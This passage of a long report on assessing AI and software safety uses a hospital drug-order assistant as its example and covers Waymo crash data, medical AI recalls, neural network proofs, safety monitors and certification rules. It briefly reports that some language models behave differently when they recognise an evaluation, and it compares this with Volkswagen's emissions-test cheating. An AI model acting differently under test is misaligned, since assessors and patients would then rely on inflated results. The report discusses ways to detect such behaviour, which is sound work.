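When staff already rely on a system, its alerts can also distort the measurement of its accuracy. The study of the second Epic model counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction partly because of the alert. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small, but Wong and colleagues say the general problem has no standard solution. The cleanest remedy is to run the system beside normal care for some months without showing anyone its predictions. The four health systems could not do this with the new model because they depended on the alerts. A hospital that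 has not yet bought the drug-order assistant could still test it this way.

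## Records of approved systems in service

In its first year, the drug-order assistant would handle 200,000 orders, far more than any trial could pay pharmacists to mark. These orders would reflect the hospital's actual mix of work and include combinations that nobody had thought to test. If somebody checked every order and found no errors, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at about three errors a year. A test of 1,000 orders with no errors would put it at about 600.

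Real records fall well short of this. Nobody marks orders for correctness in normal service, so the hospital learns of an error only when someone notices and reports it. If one error in five is reported, a year without reports is compatible with 15 errors. Updates also split the record between versions. If the developer releases a new version every month, each handles about 16,700 orders, and even with perfect reporting the upper bound for the current version is 36 errors a year. By the time an error enters the record, it has already happened to a patient.

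Calculating an error rate requires a count of demands on the system as well as a count of errors. Pan and colleagues use incident reports that lack a count of demands to classify causes, but not to calculate rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats regulatory monitoring and incident reports as ways to identify problems, and finds stronger comparative evidence in studies that relate accidents to the number of opportunities for them. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the best-studied record of this kind because it publishes its driverless mileage.

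### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in October 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and compares crash rates for 11 crash types with a human benchmark built from state mileage figures and police crash records. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%).

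The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has since made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. To calculate the human crash rate, the researchers divided police-reported crashes in the same urban areas by federal estimates of miles driven there, leaving out interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. The human data included about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

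For Waymo, the three researchers used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read each company's account of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

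| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
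| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, a difference far larger than chance would be likely to produce. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists could be due to chance, because they depend on four crashes. So could the result in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35% lower than the human rate, about half the reduction in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

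Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, while the human total includes a great deal of driving in Los Angeles, but this difference hardly affects the comparison. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.8 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is then 67% lower than the human rate, instead of 68%.

### Objections to the comparison

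People leave about half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues asked whether a "reasonable person" would have reported each Waymo crash, but the answers depend on the judgement of three people. The researchers checked these answers against signs of police involvement in the federal data, and found such signs in 68% of the crashes marked as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They consider their method conservative because it counts against Waymo many crashes that the police apparently never heard of.

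In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the same test to the federal reports. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would lift its rate from 0.32 to about 0.40 times the human rate, which would still be a large advantage.

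The accounts come from the companies. In Jang's data, 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury failed the test because the company's account never mentioned the injury. The model's output also tended to match the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, given only the text, identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. This is a reason to distrust the finding that Waymo's cars rarely hit others from behind, because Teoh and colleagues took it from the same accounts. But when Jang used the points of contact instead, the ratio of striking to being struck in the more serious rear-end crashes was still only about 0.12 for automated cars, compared with one for human drivers.

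An automated car that brakes abruptly might cause others to run into it, and counting which car struck the other would then make it look safer than it is. Jang looked for signs of this and found none. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was already stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers' cars, though the interval just includes no difference.

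Empty cars are a more serious problem for claims about injuries, because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When he counted only the driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having more empty cars on the road does reduce a town's injuries, but it doesn't make the ride safer for a passenger. As a rough check on the 81% reduction in injury crashes, doubling Waymo's 14 injury crashes to 28 would still leave its rate 62% below the human rate.

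Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities, so Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for speed limits. Waymo has worked on the related objection that its cars may drive at different hours from other people. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to build human benchmarks for different times of the day and week. Awan (2026) says in *Waymo research*, a reprint of a company blog post, that the journal Traffic Injury Prevention has accepted two new Waymo studies on time and location after peer review.

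Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own analyses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The study independently confirms the method and the arithmetic, but both it and Waymo's analyses use the crashes that Waymo reported and the miles that Waymo says it drove. US law does not require companies to report mileage.

No company other than Waymo publishes enough mileage for anyone to calculate its crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes over an unknown distance. A careless analyst can even miss such companies in the federal data, because Waymo enters "none" under the type of driver and Cruise entered "remote". A search for "none" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tows can also be misinterpreted, because operators have an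 automated car towed whenever it can't resume driving, however slight the damage. Automated cars appear to have ten times their share of serious reversing crashes if every towed car counts as a serious crash, but none if only tows of the other vehicle count.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving an automated car in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

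Waymo (2026) reports 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had. Its public dashboard lists 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large reduction, and the weak points in the evidence are now the human benchmark and the company's choice of method.

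But this figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common. A separate claim about deaths depends on how many fatal crashes are in the record:

| Fatal crashes in 220 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 |

Waymo could just about claim to be no worse than the human rate of 2.2 with one fatal crash, but not with two. These counts include crashes in which the automated car did nothing wrong. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Excluding such crashes would mean excluding them for human drivers too, which is hard to do from police records. RAND estimated that showing a modest improvement in the death rate would take billions of miles, still far more than any fleet has driven. Analysts cited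 by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped, so the record can't support claims about driving in general.

The miles were also driven by many versions of the software, most of which are no longer in use. Pan and colleagues consider field evidence valid only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same. By a strict reading of that standard, the record shows how safe Waymo's cars have been on average since 2020, but only the miles driven since the current version's release count as evidence for that version. Teoh and colleagues partly answer this concern. They found a crash rate 68% below the human one, while earlier studies put it 64% below when the project belonged to Google and 55% below in 2024, which suggests that the company has kept up its standard through many changes. This is a reason for confidence in how Waymo develops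 and releases software, but a particular update could still have introduced a new fault.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus halts with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It had already installed a correction in November, but the district said five of the 19 cases happened that month, after Waymo had told it about changes meant to solve the problem.

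Waymo's crash statistics did not reveal this problem, because none of these cars hit a child. Even if one illegal pass in 100 had led to a collision, 19 passes would have added only about 0.2 expected crashes. Stopped buses also make up such a small share of the situations Waymo's cars encounter that the cars could mishandle most of them without visibly changing the overall error rate, just as errors on the hospital's hard orders can have little effect on its overall rate.

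The fault was also systematic. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so all of them will mishandle the same scene until an engineer changes the software, and one correction can fix them all. Human drivers pass stopped buses for their own reasons, and a fine may teach each of them to stop.

Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met in Austin, so the 19 cases don't give an error rate. To show that the corrected software fails at no more than one bus in 100, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure. It could arrange these on a closed track with a borrowed bus. Once the situation to test is known, a few hundred tests of it are more useful than another 100 million ordinary miles. Driving on public roads was useful here because it brought the problem to the attention of people with cameras, but by then children had already been exposed to the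 danger. In 2026, the federal accident investigator also opened an inquiry into a separate crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

### Why fewer disengagements can mean less safety

Companies test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel before they remove the driver. A disengagement occurs each time control passes from the software to that person. California requires companies to report disengagements every year, and a falling rate per mile looks like progress.

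Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that it is wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat the number of disengagements as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers come to trust it and pay less attention, so they are less likely to take over when needed. Suppose that over some distance the software mishandles 1,000 situations and the driver rescues 990 of them. An update halves the situations to 500, but the driver, now less attentive, rescues only 97% of them. Disengagements fall from 990 to 485, but unrescued situations rise from 10 to 15.

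Cars also have simple backup systems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues point out that the backup's chance of success depends on which situations the main software passes to it. An update that removes the easy failures leaves the backup with a harder mix of situations. If regulators or investors reward a low count of interventions, the company has a reason to lower the count without improving the software, for example by telling drivers to intervene less or by choosing easier roads.

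Corrected forecasts from disengagement figures could still help a company plan its testing. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models, the same family of curves that Butler and Finelli tried, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They checked each model's earlier forecasts against what then happened and used the errors to correct later ones. In a later paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions directly on such extrapolations.

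### Recalls of medical AI

Medical devices have no usage record comparable to Waymo's mileage, so researchers have studied recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them (6%) to 182 recalls. The most common reason for recall was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported little or no clinical validation.

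The link between skipping clinical studies and later problems fits the evidence from hospitals, where systems often do worse on new patients than on their developers' data. A clinical study can reveal measurement errors before the sale that the first customers would otherwise find. But the devices compared differed in many other ways. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful elsewhere, in which case adding a study would not remove all of the difference.

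Recalls depend partly on how widely a device is used. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may be in more hospitals, with more staff to notice faults and larger departments to report them. The share of recalls within the first year is also hard to interpret, because the FDA authorised many of these devices too recently for them to have had a late recall. The 890 devices without a recall include some that work well and some whose errors nobody has noticed. If a radiologist overrules a bad reading without reporting it, the error does not appear in the data.

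### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Unlike Waymo and the device makers, Volkswagen knew about the faults that service revealed. American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its wheels on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The car used its full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

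In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable exhaust analysers to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work, expecting it to show that American diesels were clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

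After the results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and at the end of the year it recalled cars for a software update. The Californian regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit on the road. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next models without an explanation, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained that software.

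More laboratory tests would never have uncovered this, because each would have triggered the same response. The outside testers needed only three cars because they were looking for a 15-fold difference, not a rare event. They could also check the results with an exhaust analyser, which measures emissions the same way on the road as in the laboratory, whereas there is no equally convenient way to check drug orders.

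The hospital can still use the method. An AI system may behave differently under test without anyone intending it, as some language models do when they recognise an evaluation. The pharmacy could write dangerous orders for invented patients, match the format, timing and sender details of real ones, and add a few to the live stream each week. A pharmacist who knew which orders were fake would cancel any that the assistant cleared. If the assistant caught 99% of such orders in the developer's test but only 80% in the live stream, about 50 fake orders would probably be enough to reveal the difference.

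## Combining tests with proofs, safety monitors and development records

Fake orders in the live stream can expose a weak assistant, but usually only after the hospital has started to use it. Before that, random tests support a fairly modest claim. A run of 3,000 orders without an error puts the upper bound on the error rate at one in 1,000, which still allows 200 wrong orders a year. Engineers who need a stronger claim than they can practically test add other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the system, a simple monitor that can overrule the system, or records of how the developers worked.

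### Proofs about neural networks

A test shows what a network does with one input, while a formal proof can cover every input within a stated range, including those nobody would think of trying. An engineer writes down a property, such as "whenever the inputs lie between these limits, the output stays below this value", and a program searches for a proof or a counterexample. A proof establishes the bound on the output, but it does not rule out errors that the property does not cover.

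The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, related to the ACAS X prototypes that Lee and colleagues tested. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and outputs a turn. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them automatically. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

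The checks are hard because neurons switch on and off. The usual type of neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Modern tools avoid trying most of them. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and the output a − b. The engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.8. The tool first does a quick calculation that treats each neuron separately. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the output is at most 1, which is too high a bound to prove the property. The tool therefore splits the range at 0.5, where b switches on. Below 0.5, b is zero and the output is x, so it is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the output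 is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. Checking these two cases proves the property for every x in the range.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of a contest between such tools. The contest included 186 questions based on the ACAS Xu properties, with just under two minutes allowed for each. Three of the 13 tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

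An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters. The contest also included two image classifiers with 2.5 million and 3.8 million parameters, and the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions about them. These questions were much narrower than an ACAS Xu property, which covers a whole range of flight situations. Each concerned whether tiny changes to one picture could change the network's answer. The team that proposed the questions, which also built the winning tool, had left out pictures that a basic method could already settle, so the tool would probably settle more than 80% of an ordinary sample.

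Other classifiers in the contest show how proofs and tests can be combined. Their developer had trained them to make proofs easier to find. One was right on 84% of 10,000 test pictures. For 66% of the pictures, a tool proved that the classifier would still give the right answer after any change of up to two steps out of 255 in each pixel's brightness. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, was right on only 57% of pictures, with proofs for 35%. Each proof covers all changes within the limit to its own picture, but the 66% comes from a sample, so it applies to future pictures only if the sample represents them.

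The hospital's assistant would be much harder to verify. If it is a language model, it may have billions of parameters. The contest included vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but their designers shrank them to about 70,000 parameters because transformers are so hard to verify. Also, no one can write "never clear a harmful order" as a formula over the assistant's inputs.

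One set of contest questions, about sentences sent to chatbots, shows a partial way around this. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and asked for a proof that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

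The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and two others gave 58 and 94. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many tools also assume the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round, and rounding can change the answer when an output is very close to the limit. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

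For now, the hospital's developer could prove something useful about a hand-coded dose limit but not about the model behind it. A simple rule like this can also monitor the model.

### A simple monitor beside a complex system

Sizewell B can shut down its reactor with either its main protection software, which has about 100,000 lines of code, or a far simpler hard-wired backup. The protection therefore fails only if both fail on the same demand.

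Multiplying two systems' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs often failed together. Suppose two systems handle ordinary demands perfectly but each fails on 5% of the hard ones, which make up 2% of the total. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the two rates would give one joint failure in a million. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent of each other, both fail on 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 of all demands, which is one in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

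Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case in which multiplying is legitimate. They replaced the simpler system's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. Their argument runs as follows:

- A perfect monitor never fails, so the pair can fail only if the main system fails and the monitor is imperfect.
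- An imperfect monitor might fail rarely or often. They assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the main system does.
- The monitor either contains a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. A failure of the main system on one demand is therefore no evidence about the monitor, and the two probabilities multiply.

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound on the pair's failure rate is one in a million demands. Unlike a measured error rate, this figure combines a 99.9% chance that the pair never fails with a 0.1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. A hospital that buys one such system gets one of these two cases, not the average.

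The main system's figure can come from representative tests, but the monitor's is an assessor's degree of belief, based on the monitor's simplicity, a formal proof and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby assign most of the 0.1% doubt about the monitor to two risks: that someone translated the requirements into mathematics wrongly, and that the running program differs from the version in the proof. The first risk is real. When engineers first checked a number of specifications in the formal language Z by machine, most contained flaws. Littlewood and Rushby attribute about a tenth of the doubt to possible errors in the proof tool itself. These shares are judgements, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

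The multiplication also assumes that no single cause can defeat both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that the two share a fault, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood, and assume that such a fault makes the pair fail every time. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(main system fails) × P(monitor imperfect).

They suggest a C of one in 100,000, which matches the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes.

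A monitor can also fully meet its specification and still miss a hazard that the specification leaves out. If its rules cover only 90% of the main system's failures, it will miss the other 10% however well it works. The table shows how much each problem matters.

| Main system fails | Monitor imperfect | Further problem | Bound for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
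| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Shared fault, C = 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Shared fault, C = 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Rules miss 10% of the main system's failures | 1 in 10,000 |

If both parts can share a fault, making each of them ten times better hardly improves the bound. A gap in the rules makes the bound about 100 times worse than simple multiplication would give.

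Such a gap caused trouble in 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A backup should have warned the crew, but the display system ignored its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. A monitor that checked the computers against their requirements would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby recommend directly monitoring a property that matters for safety, such as whether the feed tanks hold enough fuel.

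False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, and the monitor worked as specified. Only the monitor can cause a false alarm, so the main system's reliability doesn't reduce this risk. If a false alarm could do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby would want the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one to be around one in a million, unless tests show that even a flawed monitor would seldom raise one.

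### What development records add

Under standards such as IEC 61508 and the aviation guidance DO-178B, developers document how they specified, reviewed, tested and changed their software. Aviation's safety record is a good argument for this. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) takes one failure in 10,000 hours as the lowest rate that realistic testing can demonstrate. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically that often, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual figure was around 40 airliner accidents from all causes. Aircraft software is clearly far better than tests alone can show, and careful development is plausibly part of the reason.

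Bishop's paper adds that backup systems and pilots keep most failures from becoming accidents, and that engineers can remove a fault once it has caused a failure. In his example, the software has one dangerous fault, one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, and each failure gives engineers a 10% chance of removing the fault. Removing it takes ten failures on average, so the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. This holds however often the software fails, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each repair. Bishop concedes that early users could bear more of the risk and that regulators do not accept this type of argument. The argument also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which is hard to defend when the repair means retraining a model.

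Littlewood and Strigini consider recommended practices a reasonable way to build good software, but object that there is little hard evidence of how much they help. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how much reliability a developer may claim after following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL). Bishop also finds very little evidence for inferring a failure rate from compliance with the standard.

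According to Bertolino and Strigini, an assessor would ideally have records showing how many similar programs from the same developer had no faults. Even these records would show only how likely the next program is to contain a fault, not how often it will fail, because two programs from the same process can fail at very different rates. Development records therefore suit Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, where they can support the belief that a simple monitor is perfect. They can also support the prior used in conservative Bayesian inference.

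Nobody expects a trained model to be free of faults, but its development records are still needed to interpret its test results. An assessor can use them to check whether the test orders were also in the training data, how many versions the developer tried before one passed, and whether anyone retrained the model afterwards. Without that information, the assessor cannot tell whether a perfect score on 3,000 orders was the only success in 14 attempts.

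### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some standards require one. Littlewood and Rushby describe a document that starts with claims about which losses to avoid and how often each is tolerable, then presents evidence and an argument for why the evidence justifies the claims. A claim about the whole system usually depends on claims about its parts, each supported by its own evidence.

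Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, in which the people writing the case also list reasons each claim might be false, and either answer them or state that they remain open. One such reason might be that the test orders contain none of next year's drugs.

The best-known criticism of safety cases is Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It examined the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared and approved the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, so the work had become a paperwork exercise.

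Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team went wrong by assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of confirming that all was well. Assurance 2.0 has a similar aim. The defenders' diagnosis of Nimrod is fair, but people who are already convinced that a system is safe can fill in a list of doubts carelessly too. Finding out whether recording doubts reduces accidents would take the kind of data that Littlewood and Strigini found missing for development practices.

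### A safety case for the hospital

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists now stop 2,000 of its 200,000 orders a year as dangerous. The developer adds a hand-coded checker that compares every order the assistant clears with a table of dose limits and forbidden combinations, and stops any order that breaks a rule. In a test on last year's 2,000 dangerous orders, the checker alone stops 1,800. No rule applies to the other 200, so only the assistant can catch orders like these.

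The developer's main claim is that the assistant and the checker together will let through no more than about 20 dangerous orders a year. It depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses at most 1% of the 200 dangerous orders outside the rules, or 2 a year | 300 such orders, drawn at random from two years of pharmacists' records, with none missed | The records omit dangerous orders that the pharmacists missed |
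| The checker stops every order that breaks a rule | A proof that the code matches the rules, and tests without a failure | A limit in the table may be wrong |
| Wrong patient data affects at most 1% of the 1,800 orders within the rules, or 18 a year | Staff weigh a random sample of patients, repeat their blood tests and compare the results with the records | Patients' data may change after the order |
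| No kind of dangerous order that the developer knows of gets past both | **The developer's 1,000 adversarial tests** | The developer's staff may not have thought of the worst kinds |
| The pair wrongly stops at most 0.3% of safe orders, or about 600 a year | 1,000 random safe orders, with none stopped | Some of the delays could harm patients |
| These results apply to the version the hospital will install | Development records and a locked copy of the model | Any update reopens the question |

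The figure of 20 is the sum of the 2 orders outside the rules and the 18 with wrong patient data. It is a planning figure, because the first number is an upper confidence bound and the second depends on the sample of patients. If the assistant misses 1% of the 1,800 orders within the rules, and the checker has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, that chance adds only about 0.02 expected orders a year.

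Most of the risk therefore comes from patient data, a shared cause of the kind C represents. An outdated weight misleads both the assistant and the checker, and a test on past orders won't reveal the error if it uses the same record. The hospital would gain more from weighing patients on admission than from testing the assistant on another 10,000 orders. The checker also doesn't release any of the 600 safe orders that the assistant may wrongly stop, and it may add to them. Only a better assistant could reduce that number, although more random tests could show that it is lower than 600.

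The adversarial tests appear in only one row. The developer can make them more useful by running them through the checker alone, because each dangerous order the checker lets through may call for a new rule. Leaving the tests out would not change the figure of 20, but a single dangerous order that got past both the assistant and the checker would refute the claim in that row.

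## What regulators and standards require before deployment

Even if the hospital accepts the developer's safety case, in many countries a drug-order assistant must also satisfy medical device law before anyone may sell it. Aircraft systems, driverless cars and industrial robots fall under other laws. The rules differ most in who decides whether a system can be deployed and whether anyone outside the developer has to take part. Nearly all accept the developer's own tests as evidence, and few specify an error rate that the AI must achieve.

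### Aviation

Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it. In the EU this is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and in the United States the FAA. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets the rules, runs the tests and submits the results, and the authority decides whether they are enough. The FAA lets approved employees of manufacturers make many of these decisions on its behalf.

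Engineers give each item of aircraft software a design assurance level (DAL), from A, if its failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, if its failure has no effect on safety. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A, and someone other than the author has to check 30 of them. It lists 62 objectives for level C, five of which need this independent check. The checker can work for the same company as the author.

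According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare how the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have responded. EASA is writing general guidance before it approves products, while the FAA is learning from individual products before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer all work for manufacturers, which would save money if one approval counted in both Europe and the United States.

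EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI. A tool whose output someone fully and independently verifies may need no qualification. A safety-related tool that people rely on without such checks does. EASA sets out the details in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA describes that issue as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but it can refer to the paper when it agrees terms for a particular project. The main requirements for a trained model are:

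| Subject | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Data | The data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the operational design domain |
| Performance | The model meets its targets on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
| Generalisation | There is a quantified limit on how much worse the model does on new inputs |
| Robustness | Noise, small changes and unusual conditions do not upset the model |
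| Coverage | The checks leave no gap in the operational design domain |
| Conversion | The version on the aircraft behaves like the version the engineers trained |

The requirement on generalisation is harder to meet than it looks. In the textbook version, the n training examples are independent random draws from real use, and the training procedure could have produced any of H different models. Then, with 95% confidence,

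error rate ≤ error on the training examples + √((ln H + 3) / 2n).

The number of possible models, H, matters because a procedure with more models to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, H is 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ and ln H is about 288,000. Bringing the last term down to 1% would then take 1.4 billion examples. A separate random test needs far fewer, because the engineers fix the model before the test, so only one model could pass by luck. By the 3/n rule, 300 such tests without a failure put the upper bound at 1%. Tighter formulas than the textbook one exist, but a developer who can draw random tests will usually learn more from the tests.

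To check coverage, EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into small boxes and confirming that each contains enough data and that the model behaves stably there. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so dividing each into ten ranges would give 100,000 boxes, and running 300 tests in each box would take 30 million tests. Ten inputs would give 10 billion boxes, and a camera image has millions of inputs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) treats this problem as a significant engineering hurdle. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite test set can certify a model across a large input space, and turns to formal proofs, which so far work best on small networks. EASA accepts that the field needs more research into practical ways to meet the agency's objectives.

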